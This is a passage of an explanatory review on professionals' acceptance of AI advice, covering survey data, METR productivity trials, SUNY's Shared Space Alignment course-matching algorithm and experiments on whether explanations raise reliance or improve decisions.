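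The public reacts in the same direction but less strongly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 when nobody mentioned AI and 3.58 when the physician used it for treatment. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15. Ratings fell even when the physician used AI for administrative work, although this use has no obvious bearing on medical skill.

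Because AI use can harm a professional's reputation only if others find out, the stigma may lead some to hide their use instead of avoiding AI. This would make surveys and official usage figures less reliable.

### What university staff say

Staff in higher education readily use AI for some tasks and object to it for others. EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, received 1,960 responses to a survey in autumn 2025. According to its report, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, 94% of respondents had used AI tools for work in the previous six months. Only 11% said their employer required it, so most of this use was voluntary. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, which would make these figures too high for university staff in general.

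Most respondents used AI as a writing assistant, most commonly for brainstorming (63%), drafting emails (62%) and summarising documents or meetings (61%). When asked about the most promising opportunities, 70% chose automating repetitive processes but only 16% chose evaluating student work. These answers help explain why nearly everyone in one survey used AI while only 15% of institutions in another used it to process transfer credit.

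Uncertainty about the rules did not seem to discourage people. Among respondents, 46% knew of no policy on using AI for work, and 56% had used tools that their institution did not provide. Of the roughly 120 people who had not used AI recently, only 15 blamed unclear policies, while more than half said they didn't want to use it. Participants in Yu and colleagues' interviews described uncertainty as a deterrent, but they were talking about patients and lawsuits, where a mistake can do more harm than one in an email. Workload had mixed effects in the EDUCAUSE survey, where 65% of respondents hoped AI would relieve them of administrative work but 46% lacked the time to learn the skills they needed.

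Interviews at one American institution suggest that staff object most when a tool takes over the work they see as central to their profession. A research team writing in eCampus News interviewed 34 people who worked in admissions or student advising. Both groups liked the idea of automating routine work such as calculating grade averages, and nobody feared losing their job. Admissions staff resisted AI more strongly than advisers did. They took pride in reading applications and judging each applicant as a whole, trusted colleagues' judgment over an algorithm's, and in some cases felt that using AI would mean shirking their responsibilities. Advisers doubted that AI could give students emotional support, but they saw it as adding to their work rather than replacing it.

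The admissions staff expected to keep their jobs but thought that AI would take away the part that gave the job its purpose. A more accurate tool would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it.

Familiarity doesn't necessarily remove such objections either. For *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), Gerard, Macleod and colleagues surveyed students and staff at Ulster University in Northern Ireland each February from 2024 to 2026, and received 2,023 responses in all. Over that time, teaching staff's agreement that they had experience with AI text generators rose by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and their agreement that they used AI in their work rose by 0.82 points.

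Trust in AI to mark students' work was low in every group and did not change significantly. Nearly half of respondents strongly disagreed that they trusted it, and only about 10% agreed. Yet the same groups consistently thought AI text generators could benefit students.

Gerard and colleagues asked about AI marking in general, without naming a tool or saying how accurate it was, so their survey can't show whether the distrust was justified. They surveyed only 35 to 74 teaching staff each year and could have missed a modest change in this group's trust. But they would probably have seen a large rise, and they saw none alongside the large rise in experience.

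### When a tool seems more useful than it is

In the acceptance models, perceived usefulness is a cause of use, whether or not the perception is correct. The clearest evidence that it can be wrong comes from programmers. Code-writing tools do more than recommend an answer, but the programmer still decides what to keep. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

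Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers could work without AI on any task, so they slowed themselves down by choosing a tool they thought was helping. They also timed each task themselves, and their records contradicted their overall impression. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects deeply, so the AI may have had less to add than it would elsewhere.

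The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimate that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true savings are probably larger. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI seemed most useful. Lower pay may have made this worse, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to record their time. METR considers the new estimates unreliable, but thinks developers were probably getting more benefit from AI in early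 2026 than a year before.

Newer models have increased the benefit. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who worked with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the company's older Opus 4.6. Everyone in this pilot used AI, so it compared the two models with each other but not with working alone.

Better tools do not make people's estimates of their benefit accurate. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that AI encourages people to do things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead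 of a week, even though it matters little to the project.

Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who reported the largest gains, at least tenfold on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial or because their work differs from other people's.

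A tool that saves its user time can still create work for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that the tools made coding more productive, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, the bottleneck was code review, the stage at which colleagues check new code. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. A developer who judges an agent by how quickly she finishes her own part will overlook the extra time her reviewers spend.

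## Can a tool be rebuilt around its users' objections?

Staff and faculty complained that the SUNY tool matched words rather than course content, so Kwak and colleagues built a new algorithm. It finds approved matches much more often than the earlier one. But nobody has published figures on whether staff and faculty accept more of its suggestions.

Developers could act on this complaint because it was about the suggestions themselves. A professor who thinks only faculty should have a say in credit decisions would object just as much to a tool that made perfect suggestions.

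### How Shared Space Alignment works

Colleges describe similar courses differently. One abbreviates its descriptions, another adds the same disclaimer to many entries, and each has its own jargon. These habits affect the vectors that a language model produces from these descriptions, so two courses can look alike because of their wording or different despite covering the same material.

Kwak and colleagues treated each college's catalogue as if it were a separate language. They adapted a machine-translation method that lines up the word vectors of several languages, and called their version Shared Space Alignment (SSA). It works as follows:

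1. A language model turns each course's title and description into a vector.
2. Each college gets its own matrix, a grid of numbers that converts its course vectors into vectors in a space shared by all the colleges.
3. To translate a course from college A to college B, the program applies A's matrix and then reverses B's matrix. The result is a position among college B's own courses.
4. For pairs of courses that faculty have already approved as equivalent, the program measures how far the translated course lands from its true match. It then adjusts the matrices to reduce the error, and repeats this for pairs of colleges across the system.

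The program looks for the matrices that make the following distance as small as possible across the approved pairs:

$$\lVert a\,M_A M_B^{\top} - b \rVert$$

Here $a$ is the vector of a course at college A, $b$ is the vector of its approved match at college B, and $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the two colleges' matrices. Each matrix must be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect a college's whole set of courses but can't stretch it or move one course relative to another. This rule stops the program from moving each approved course separately onto its match. It also makes a matrix easy to reverse, by swapping its rows and columns (the $\top$ in the formula).

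The shared space also requires only 52 matrices for the 52 SUNY colleges in the study, whereas translating separately between every pair would require 1,326. Two colleges with no agreements between them can still be compared if both have agreements with other colleges.

One approved match can help to find another. Suppose, for example, that vectors have only two numbers and that college B's matrix leaves them unchanged, so the shared space is the same as B's own.

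| Course | Vector at college A | After A's matrix | Vector at college B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Economics | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.28, 0.96) |

Before training, A's economics course has the same vector as B's statistics course. Its cosine similarity is 1 with B's statistics and 0.8 with B's economics, so the tool suggests the wrong course. But faculty have approved the match between the two statistics courses, so the program looks for a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.6). This one does:

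$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

It rotates all of A's courses by about 37 degrees. For economics, the result is

$$(0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.6,\;\; 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8) = (0.28,\ 0.96)$$

which is the vector of B's economics course. The tool now suggests the right match, although nobody has approved a match for economics.

One approved pair would not be enough in practice, because a mirror-image matrix also turns (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.6) but moves economics to (1, 0), which is again closer to B's statistics course. Kwak and colleagues had 156,968 approved pairs. Real catalogues also don't differ by a perfect rotation, so translated courses land only near their matches.

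Unlike the machine-translation method, SSA measures errors in the receiving college's space rather than the shared space. Kwak and colleagues report that this improved accuracy. If the matrices are exactly orthogonal, however, the two errors are equal, because rotating two points together doesn't change the distance between them. Any gain would then have to come from another detail of the training.

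### Internships, practicums and "topics" courses

To see what SSA had changed, Kwak and colleagues drew maps of the course vectors before and after alignment and looked for the groups that had shifted most. They describe four:

| College | Courses in the group | Subjects | What the courses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY Cortland | 11 | 6 | "Internship" in the title |
| SUNY Oswego | 8 | 5 | "Practicum" in the title |
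| Suffolk County Community College | 7 | 6 | "Independent study" in the title |
| SUNY Polytechnic Institute | 6 | 3 | "Topics" in the title and the same disclaimer |

The Cortland group included Internship in Public History and Pre-Law Internship. Their descriptions gave little more than department codes such as HIS or POL, so the language model had probably grouped them by the word "internship". After alignment, each course moved closer to others in its own subject. The original grouping looks like the problem that staff and faculty had described, and SSA seems to have reduced it.

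These examples are the most striking ones, so they aren't representative. Kwak and colleagues also measured how tightly courses cluster by subject, using the US government's classification of academic programmes. Across all the colleges, courses became more tightly clustered in 45 of 46 subjects. Within individual colleges, they did so in about 92% of college-subject pairs.

The result for individual colleges is puzzling because an exactly orthogonal matrix applies the same rotation or reflection to every course at a college, so it can't bring two of them closer together. Either the trained matrices were only roughly orthogonal, or another step altered the vectors. If whatever caused the result also pulled all courses closer together regardless of subject, the subject groups would look tighter even if the model had become no better at telling subjects apart.

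A more basic problem is that grouping courses more tightly by subject would tend to bring together pairs that the participants wanted the tool to separate. In their two best examples, both within a single subject, they objected to matching one algebra course with another, and a course on Asian-American communities with one on South Asian Americans. The paper does not report what the new model suggests for either example. SSA also still relies on cosine similarity, so it can't show when articulation should go only one way.

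### How much the accuracy improved

Better evidence comes from testing whether the new model picks the course that faculty had approved. Kwak and colleagues divided the approved pairs into five parts, trained the matrices on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The most accurate version combined SSA with OpenAI's language model and Course2vec, which derives a course's vector from the order in which students take courses.

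| Method | Approved course comes first | Approved course in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (2019) | 13.9% | 35.6% |
| SBERT, the model in the surveys | 41.3% | 71.3% |
| OpenAI and Course2vec with SSA | 76.4% | 92.8% |

The 5.5-fold improvement described in the paper's abstract is over the 2019 method, which staff and faculty never judged in the surveys. The new model puts the approved course first 1.85 times as often as SBERT, which they did judge. The change is still large, since SBERT left the approved course out of its first five suggestions in 29% of cases, compared with 7% for the new model.

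SSA accounts for most of this gain. Adding it to SBERT raised the share of approved courses in first place by 63%, which implies a score of about 67%. The rest of the gain came from the newer language model and the enrolment data. Adding SSA to the 2019 method roughly doubled its score, to 28.1%.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the complaints. The 2019 method already translated courses between colleges' vector spaces, and researchers might have combined that idea with a better language model without running a survey. But the complaints did give Kwak and colleagues a reason to examine shared words and disclaimers as sources of error.

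The reported figures may also overstate the program's accuracy on courses that faculty have never matched. The average SUNY course appears in 2.6 approved pairs, so if the researchers split the data by pair, the program will often have trained on a test course as part of another pair. Kwak and colleagues also list as a limitation that a college with no approved matches can't use SSA at all.

### The projection of 1.7 million new matches

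Kwak and colleagues then used a version of SSA without the enrolment data to look for equivalent courses that SUNY had not yet approved. For each of 120,749 courses, they found the most similar course at each of the other colleges and kept the pair if its cosine similarity was above 0.547. This produced 2,787,526 new pairs, about 23 for every course. They multiplied this total by 61.23%, the average acceptance rate in the two surveys, and projected that staff and faculty could accept about 1.7 million pairs. SUNY would then have nearly 12 times as many approved matches as it has now.

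The cut-off of 0.547 is the first weak point. The program always finds a most similar course, so the researchers needed a minimum score for keeping a pair. They chose it by comparing approved pairs, which had an average similarity of 0.869, with random pairs of lower-level courses that had no agreement, which averaged 0.321. But the program proposes the closest of about 2,300 courses at the average college, not a random one, and that course could easily score above 0.547 and still be wrong, as in the algebra example.

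The acceptance rate is a bigger problem. Participants in the surveys saw seven suggestions at a time, and 61% is the share of lists from which they picked a course. Each of the new pairs is a single suggestion. The projection changes a great deal depending on how often the accepted course was the first on the list:

| Position of the accepted course on SBERT's list | Acceptance rate for the first suggestion | New matches |
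|---|---|---|
| Always first | 61% | 1.7 million |
| First in 58% of cases | 35% | 1.0 million |
| Equally likely to be anywhere | 9% | 0.2 million |

The middle row uses the SUNY accuracy test, where 58% of the approved courses in SBERT's top five suggestions were ranked first. All of these figures are based on people's responses to the old model, so none of them is a forecast.

Kwak and colleagues call their projection conservative because the new model is more accurate and addresses the participants' main complaint. But they also write that they don't know whether greater accuracy would outweigh the closer scrutiny of real decisions, so they can't treat the projection as a lower bound. Faculty may also be less likely to accept the new pairs than a typical suggestion, because they have already approved many of the obvious matches. And because the data include only approvals, some of the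 new pairs may be ones that faculty considered and refused.

Only 324,431 of the new pairs, or 12%, would help community college students move to a four-year college, the most common route among SUNY's existing agreements. Almost half connect one four-year college with another, and a third run from four-year to two-year colleges. At an acceptance rate of 61%, students on the main route would gain about 199,000 matches in addition to the existing 58,961, a large increase but much smaller than the headline figure.

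Someone would also have to review the 2.8 million pairs, which would take about 232,000 hours at five minutes each. Kwak and colleagues suggest that a faculty committee could check a sample of the predicted matches instead of approving every one. The software would then decide most cases, so it would no longer be a recommendation tool in the usual sense. However, if reviewers judged 400 of the new pairs chosen at random, they could estimate the missing acceptance rate to within about five percentage points.

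### The CourseWise pilot

Pardos's laboratory and its spin-off company, Equivalence Systems, have turned this research into a platform called CourseWise. The National Association of Higher Education Systems (NASH) is piloting it with them. According to NASH's *Transforming Transfer Pathways Through Artificial Intelligence*, the pilot covers more than 120 campuses in systems that include SUNY, Texas A&M and the University of Hawai'i, and access was free in 2025–2026.

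Feedback seems to have changed the interface as well as the algorithm. Vance of Texas A&M told Government Technology that early versions offered 10 to 12 suggestions and included carpentry courses among the matches for physics. By December 2025 the platform showed one main suggestion, which staff could approve or deny. According to Walden's report on a talk by Pardos at AACRAO's 2025 annual meeting, reviewers can also see which other colleges have accepted a credit.

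Because staff approve or deny one suggested pair at a time, the acceptance rate is easy to calculate. Neither the developers nor their partners appear to have published it. Daniel Knox of NASH told Government Technology that the algorithm's accuracy was now "on par with human mappings", but the article gives no figures. AACRAO's webinar notice *CourseWise* (2026) advertises "increasing credit acceptance rates", also without a number. That phrase may refer to the share of students' credits that colleges accept, which could rise even if staff rejected most of the tool's suggestions.

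The number of campuses is a poor measure of use. Three of the Texas A&M system's 12 universities were still preparing to test the tool when Government Technology reported on the pilot. In Community College Journal's *Overcoming transfer obstacles with AI*, Pardos describes plans for a dashboard to track how often courses count towards degrees and how quickly credits transfer. Those outcomes matter more to students than an acceptance rate, but they wouldn't show whether staff found the suggestions convincing.

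The survey by Kilgore and Boeding doesn't provide the missing evidence either. Nine of 11 institutions that used AI for transfer credit said it had made their evaluations more accurate, and 11 of 12 said it had reduced staff workload. Seven of 10 saw no change in how much faculty engaged with credit decisions. These are administrators' impressions of various products, and Kilgore and Boeding did not ask how often staff accepted a suggestion.

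### Changing the rules around the tool

Some objections concern the rules that colleges work under, which a developer can't change. Accreditors, the agencies that certify American colleges, addressed one such objection in October 2025. Their joint council, C-RAC, which represents seven agencies that oversee 3,000 institutions, said that using AI to evaluate credits "does not conflict with accreditation standards, policies or practices" (HLC, *Accreditors Back Use of AI in Credit Transfer Evaluations*). Palmer (2025), in *Accreditors Encourage AI Use to Boost Credit Transfer Process*, points out that the statement encourages colleges to use AI but does not require it.

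This probably removed a minor obstacle. When Kilgore and Boeding asked institutions without AI what they would need to adopt it, a third chose a policy from their accreditor, while 90% chose staff training and 82% chose additional funding.

A new federal rule could have more effect. According to Blake (2026), in *Colleges Prepare for Credit Transfer Regulations*, accreditors must ensure from July 2027 that colleges give students a written explanation for every credit they deny and a chance to appeal. This will add work to rejecting a match but not to accepting one. Blake reports that interest in at least one AI platform for evaluating credits has surged since the government proposed its rules. If staff accept more suggestions after July 2027, the extra paperwork for rejections could be the cause, rather than the algorithm.

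### Hospital alerts before and after a redesign

There is better evidence from hospitals on what happens when developers redesign a tool around its users. Hospital software shows clinicians alerts that recommend a test, drug or precaution. Many of these alerts use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but clinicians still choose whether to act on them.

One medical team revised an alert in several phases to suit the clinicians who received it. The second and third phases increased the number of alerts without significantly changing what clinicians did. The fourth phase cut alerts from 44.1 to 14.9 a day, and the share that clinicians acted on rose from 0.24% to 7.73%.

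That is a 32-fold increase in the acceptance rate, but part of it comes from showing fewer alerts. The number of alerts clinicians acted on rose 11-fold, from about one every nine days to slightly more than one a day. They still took no action on 92% of alerts. The team compared results before and after the change without a control group, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

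A redesign can also remove features that some users like. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* describes a randomised trial of two alerts for patients with heart failure, a custom one designed with clinicians and a commercial one. In interviews, clinicians rated the custom alert as easier to use (65.7 out of 100, against 53.4), but with only 21 people interviewed, the difference could be due to chance. Five of the 21 preferred the commercial alert, two because it was shorter and two because they could dismiss it.

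Even the most common complaint may not be the main reason people reject a tool. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* asked nurses about an alert that recommended flu vaccination. The barrier nurses mentioned most often was a mistaken belief that they were not allowed to order the vaccine themselves. The researchers added a line to the alert saying that nurses could order it without a doctor's signature, then randomly assigned patients to the old or new version for five weeks.

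The new wording barely changed the number of times the alert appeared per patient, which should have fallen if many more nurses had ordered the vaccine. The team then began to review the rules that triggered the alert and the responses it offered. Nurses had also complained that they couldn't easily record that a patient had refused the vaccine, which would have stopped the alert from coming back.

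The complaint that SUNY's tool matched words could be similar. It was the most common objection in the surveys, but participants may have rejected suggestions mainly because they lacked a syllabus or doubted the other college's standards. CourseWise's developers could test this by randomly showing reviewers either SBERT's first suggestion or the new model's, for courses where faculty have already settled the right answer. If the new model made more correct suggestions and reviewers also accepted a larger share of them than of SBERT's correct suggestions, the redesign would have improved both the advice and reviewers' willingness to accept good advice.

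## Do explanations make professionals more willing to accept advice?

In a field experiment at a large fashion company, staff accepted advice more often from a model they could not inspect than from one they could. By contrast, Danish physicians who complained that they couldn't see how an AI tool worked were less likely to use it. Developers usually respond to this complaint by adding an explanation, because they assume people accept advice they understand.

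### Four kinds of explanation

One kind of explanation is a model simple enough for its users to read. For example, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used a model that predicts how many bicycles people will hire in a given hour. It starts from a baseline and adds or subtracts a separate amount for each of six factors:

$$\text{predicted rentals} = \text{baseline} + f_1(\text{time of day}) + f_2(\text{temperature}) + \dots$$

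Suppose the baseline is 190, and the model adds 150 for five in the afternoon and 60 for a warm day, then subtracts 40 for rain. The prediction is 360, and a user can see that the time of day mattered most.

Many models are too complex to read in this way, so developers add reasons for each output. These may be a heat map of the part of an image that influenced the prediction, a set of similar past cases, or a paragraph of text. Bohlen and colleagues point out that reasons produced afterwards only approximate what the model did. Text from a large language model may be even less faithful. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) note in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that such a model produces both its recommendation and its reasons by predicting text, so the reasons are a plausible story rather than a record of how it reached the recommendation.

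A confidence score estimates how likely the output is to be right but doesn't give reasons. A track record shows how well the tool has done on earlier cases.

### Two models at Tapestry

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, studied the employees at Tapestry who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Tapestry owns Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. As Brown explains in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, for half of the decisions employees received a recommendation from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received a recommendation from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Employees could follow the simple model's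 arithmetic but not the machine-learning model's.

They accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than the simple model's. When the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led stores to run out of stock more often, sell fewer items and take in less revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They offer two explanations. The first is "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a readable model's advice because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it. In a hypothetical example, a store has sold 10, 6 and 4 handbags in the last three weeks, most recent first, and the model gives these weeks weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. It recommends 7.6 bags, or 8 in practice. An employee who decides that last week's 10 was a fluke can replace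 it with 5, redo the sum and send 5 bags, which she couldn't do if the model's workings were hidden. Her reasoning feels sound, but the 10 may have been the start of a trend.

The second explanation is that employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. The employees could not check its reasoning, so they relied on the judgment of people who shared their knowledge and experience. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing", and think that it and the model's opacity together raised acceptance.

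The experiment can't separate these two causes, because the models differed in several ways at once. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company was replacing the simple model with the newer one, so employees may already have known the old model's faults. The old model also ignored promotions and holidays, so an employee who knew a holiday was coming had a good reason to overrule it, even if overruling lowered sales on average. A cleaner test would give everyone the same model and explain it only to some.

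### The same model with and without an explanation

Altintas and colleagues ran such a test with 609 online participants, all college graduates, who acted as managers of a bread shop. In each of 30 rounds, most of them decided how many loaves to order, saw an AI's recommendation and chose between the two numbers. (A control group had no AI.) Daily demand was either steady, between 450 and 550 loaves, or variable, between 50 and 950. The AI was the same for everyone, but the information about it differed:

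| Information about the AI | Followed it, steady demand | Followed it, variable demand | Trust afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 40.1% | 50.1% | 4.09 |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 41.7% | 50.8% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% | 4.33 |
| Its total profit so far, beside the participant's own | 41.2% | 54.8% | 4.84 |

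Across both levels of demand, participants who received the full explanation followed the AI in 35.7% of rounds, compared with 45.2% for those who had only a general description. Those who saw only the calculation followed it in 39.9% of rounds, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. Participants' comments suggested that those who had learned how the AI worked thought they could choose a better order themselves. They were usually wrong, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI. This resembles the overconfident troubleshooting at Tapestry, but neither colleagues' involvement nor a difference between models can explain it here.

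Participants who saw a track record comparing the AI's profit with their own trusted the AI more than any other group did. However, they followed it in 48.2% of rounds, not significantly more than the 45.2% among participants given a general description. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers recruited the track-record group in September 2022, four months after everyone else. Still, the result is more encouraging than that of the business school experiment, where seeing each of a model's forecasts beside the true result made people less likely to choose the model. A running total may reduce confidence less because a single bad day hardly changes the total.

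In this experiment, participants' trust in the AI was a poor indicator of how often they followed it. When demand was variable, they followed the AI more often than when it was steady (48.3% against 37.5%) but trusted it less (3.82 against 4.82). Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who face unpredictable demand lose confidence in their own orders as well as in the AI.

Researchers sometimes expect people to accept a model's advice more readily if they can see how it works. Bohlen and colleagues tested this with 280 online participants and the bicycle model. Some participants saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions, and others were told nothing about how it worked. Before making 20 predictions, 180 of them had to decide whether to use the model. Of those who had seen the graphs, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of the others (p = 0.724). The 95% confidence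 interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +18 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful gain or a moderate loss. Participants who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles against 116, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Being able to adjust the model's predictions mattered more than understanding them. When participants could change the predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged.

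Participants in Bohlen and colleagues' study saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the graphs described the model in general rather than any one prediction. They made a single choice for all 20 predictions, so unlike the Tapestry employees, they had little opportunity to scrutinize individual recommendations. This may be why the readable model did not reduce acceptance in this study.

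### When an explanation raises use

The clearest increase comes from a study of internal investment decisions, which Tom Gubini and Svenja Marsula describe in FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*. Participants acted as managers and chose either which of three machines to buy or which of three people to hire. Both decisions used comparable criteria, such as annual cost and expected years of service. Participants could pay a small amount for an algorithm's advice.

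Without an explanation, about 50% of people asked for advice on choosing a machine, but only about 20% asked for advice on hiring an employee. An explanation led more people to ask about hiring but had no effect for machines, so the shares became nearly the same. People may have needed less persuasion about machines because they already thought an algorithm was suited to comparing them.

The explanation that increased use the most was a list of five reasons why the company's management thought the algorithm's advice was worth having. A more technical explanation also increased use, but by less. The study therefore shows that a recommendation from management can persuade people to consult a tool, but not that people accept its advice once they understand it. Almost 80% of those who asked for the advice took it into account, so the main obstacle in this study was getting participants to ask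 for it.

People may also skip an optional explanation. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the nightly price of a rental property. An AI or a human adviser then recommended a higher or lower price that would increase their expected revenue. Only half asked for an explanation, and students were less likely to ask the AI than the human. Many of those who asked still kept their original price.

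The explanations may still have helped, because the students who asked for them may have been the most doubtful to begin with. They were somewhat more willing to accept advice from the AI than from the human, so a general dislike of AI does not explain why they ignored its explanations. The researchers suggest that students thought the AI was good with data but unlikely to explain itself in terms they would understand.

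An explanation can lower acceptance for a good reason, and people may avoid explanations because of what they could reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

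### Following more advice without deciding better

Lane and colleagues measured both acceptance of advice and the quality of decisions in an experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. There, 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition should advance to the next round. Some worked alone. Others saw a pass or fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, either by itself or with written reasons.

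Lane and colleagues found that screeners followed the AI's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with reasons, on criteria that depend on opinion. Reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria, perhaps because a screener can check a fact in the application. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts, but "expert" meant an employee, sponsor or reviewer of MIT Solve, not necessarily someone with long experience in health care.

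The extra acceptance did not improve decisions. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version, only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. Screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more entries that an independent panel of experts would have let through. The panel was also giving an opinion about which ventures were promising, so these rejections were disagreements with experts and may not have been mistakes.

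Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had a firmer standard, the patient's diagnosis. In one of their two experiments, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The AI was right for ten of the 12 images. The table shows how much its help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

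| What the AI provided | When it was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Also a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Also a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People who received a written explanation followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall result was the best of the four only because the AI was right so often. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation improved results by 4.8 points when the AI was right and worsened them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate tool, the explanation would do net harm when the tool was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

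The pattern was different among 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases. A prediction with a confidence score raised this by 25.8 percentage points. With a written explanation added, the gain was 17.7 points. The difference is not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the explanation did harm, but it didn't produce the improvement it produced among lay people.

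Wrong advice had little effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' training. That may be partly right, since medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more. But the physicians were nearly always wrong without the AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall and the experiment couldn't have detected much harm from wrong advice.

The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A doctor who recognizes when she may be wrong can order a test or ask a specialist, though the experiment did not allow either.

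### Which explanations help, and whom

Some explanations improve decisions, but the gains are small. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on more than one kind of data and found that adding a plain-language explanation raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. That amounted to 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The increase in odds only just reached statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.00 to 1.33. The explanation did not measurably reduce participants' ability to override wrong advice.

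Other recent experiments found no gain from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence grew over these steps, even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy. They had also learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but they still followed it less often than they should have.

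What people look at may matter more than whether they receive an explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people judging an AI's advice on shift plans. They welcomed the explanations but were no more likely to accept the advice, and they spent less time looking at the shift plan itself, relying on the explanation instead of their own check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers, those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence.

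These findings suggest that the right explanation depends on the decision it is meant to affect. A short account of a tool's benefits can persuade people to consult it for a task they think unsuited to algorithms, such as hiring, but is unlikely to help them judge a particular suggestion. For repeated forecasts, such as stock levels, a manager who wants staff to accept good advice should probably show them how the tool has performed compared with their own decisions, rather than how it calculates its forecasts. The evidence that this increases trust is stronger than the evidence that it increases use.

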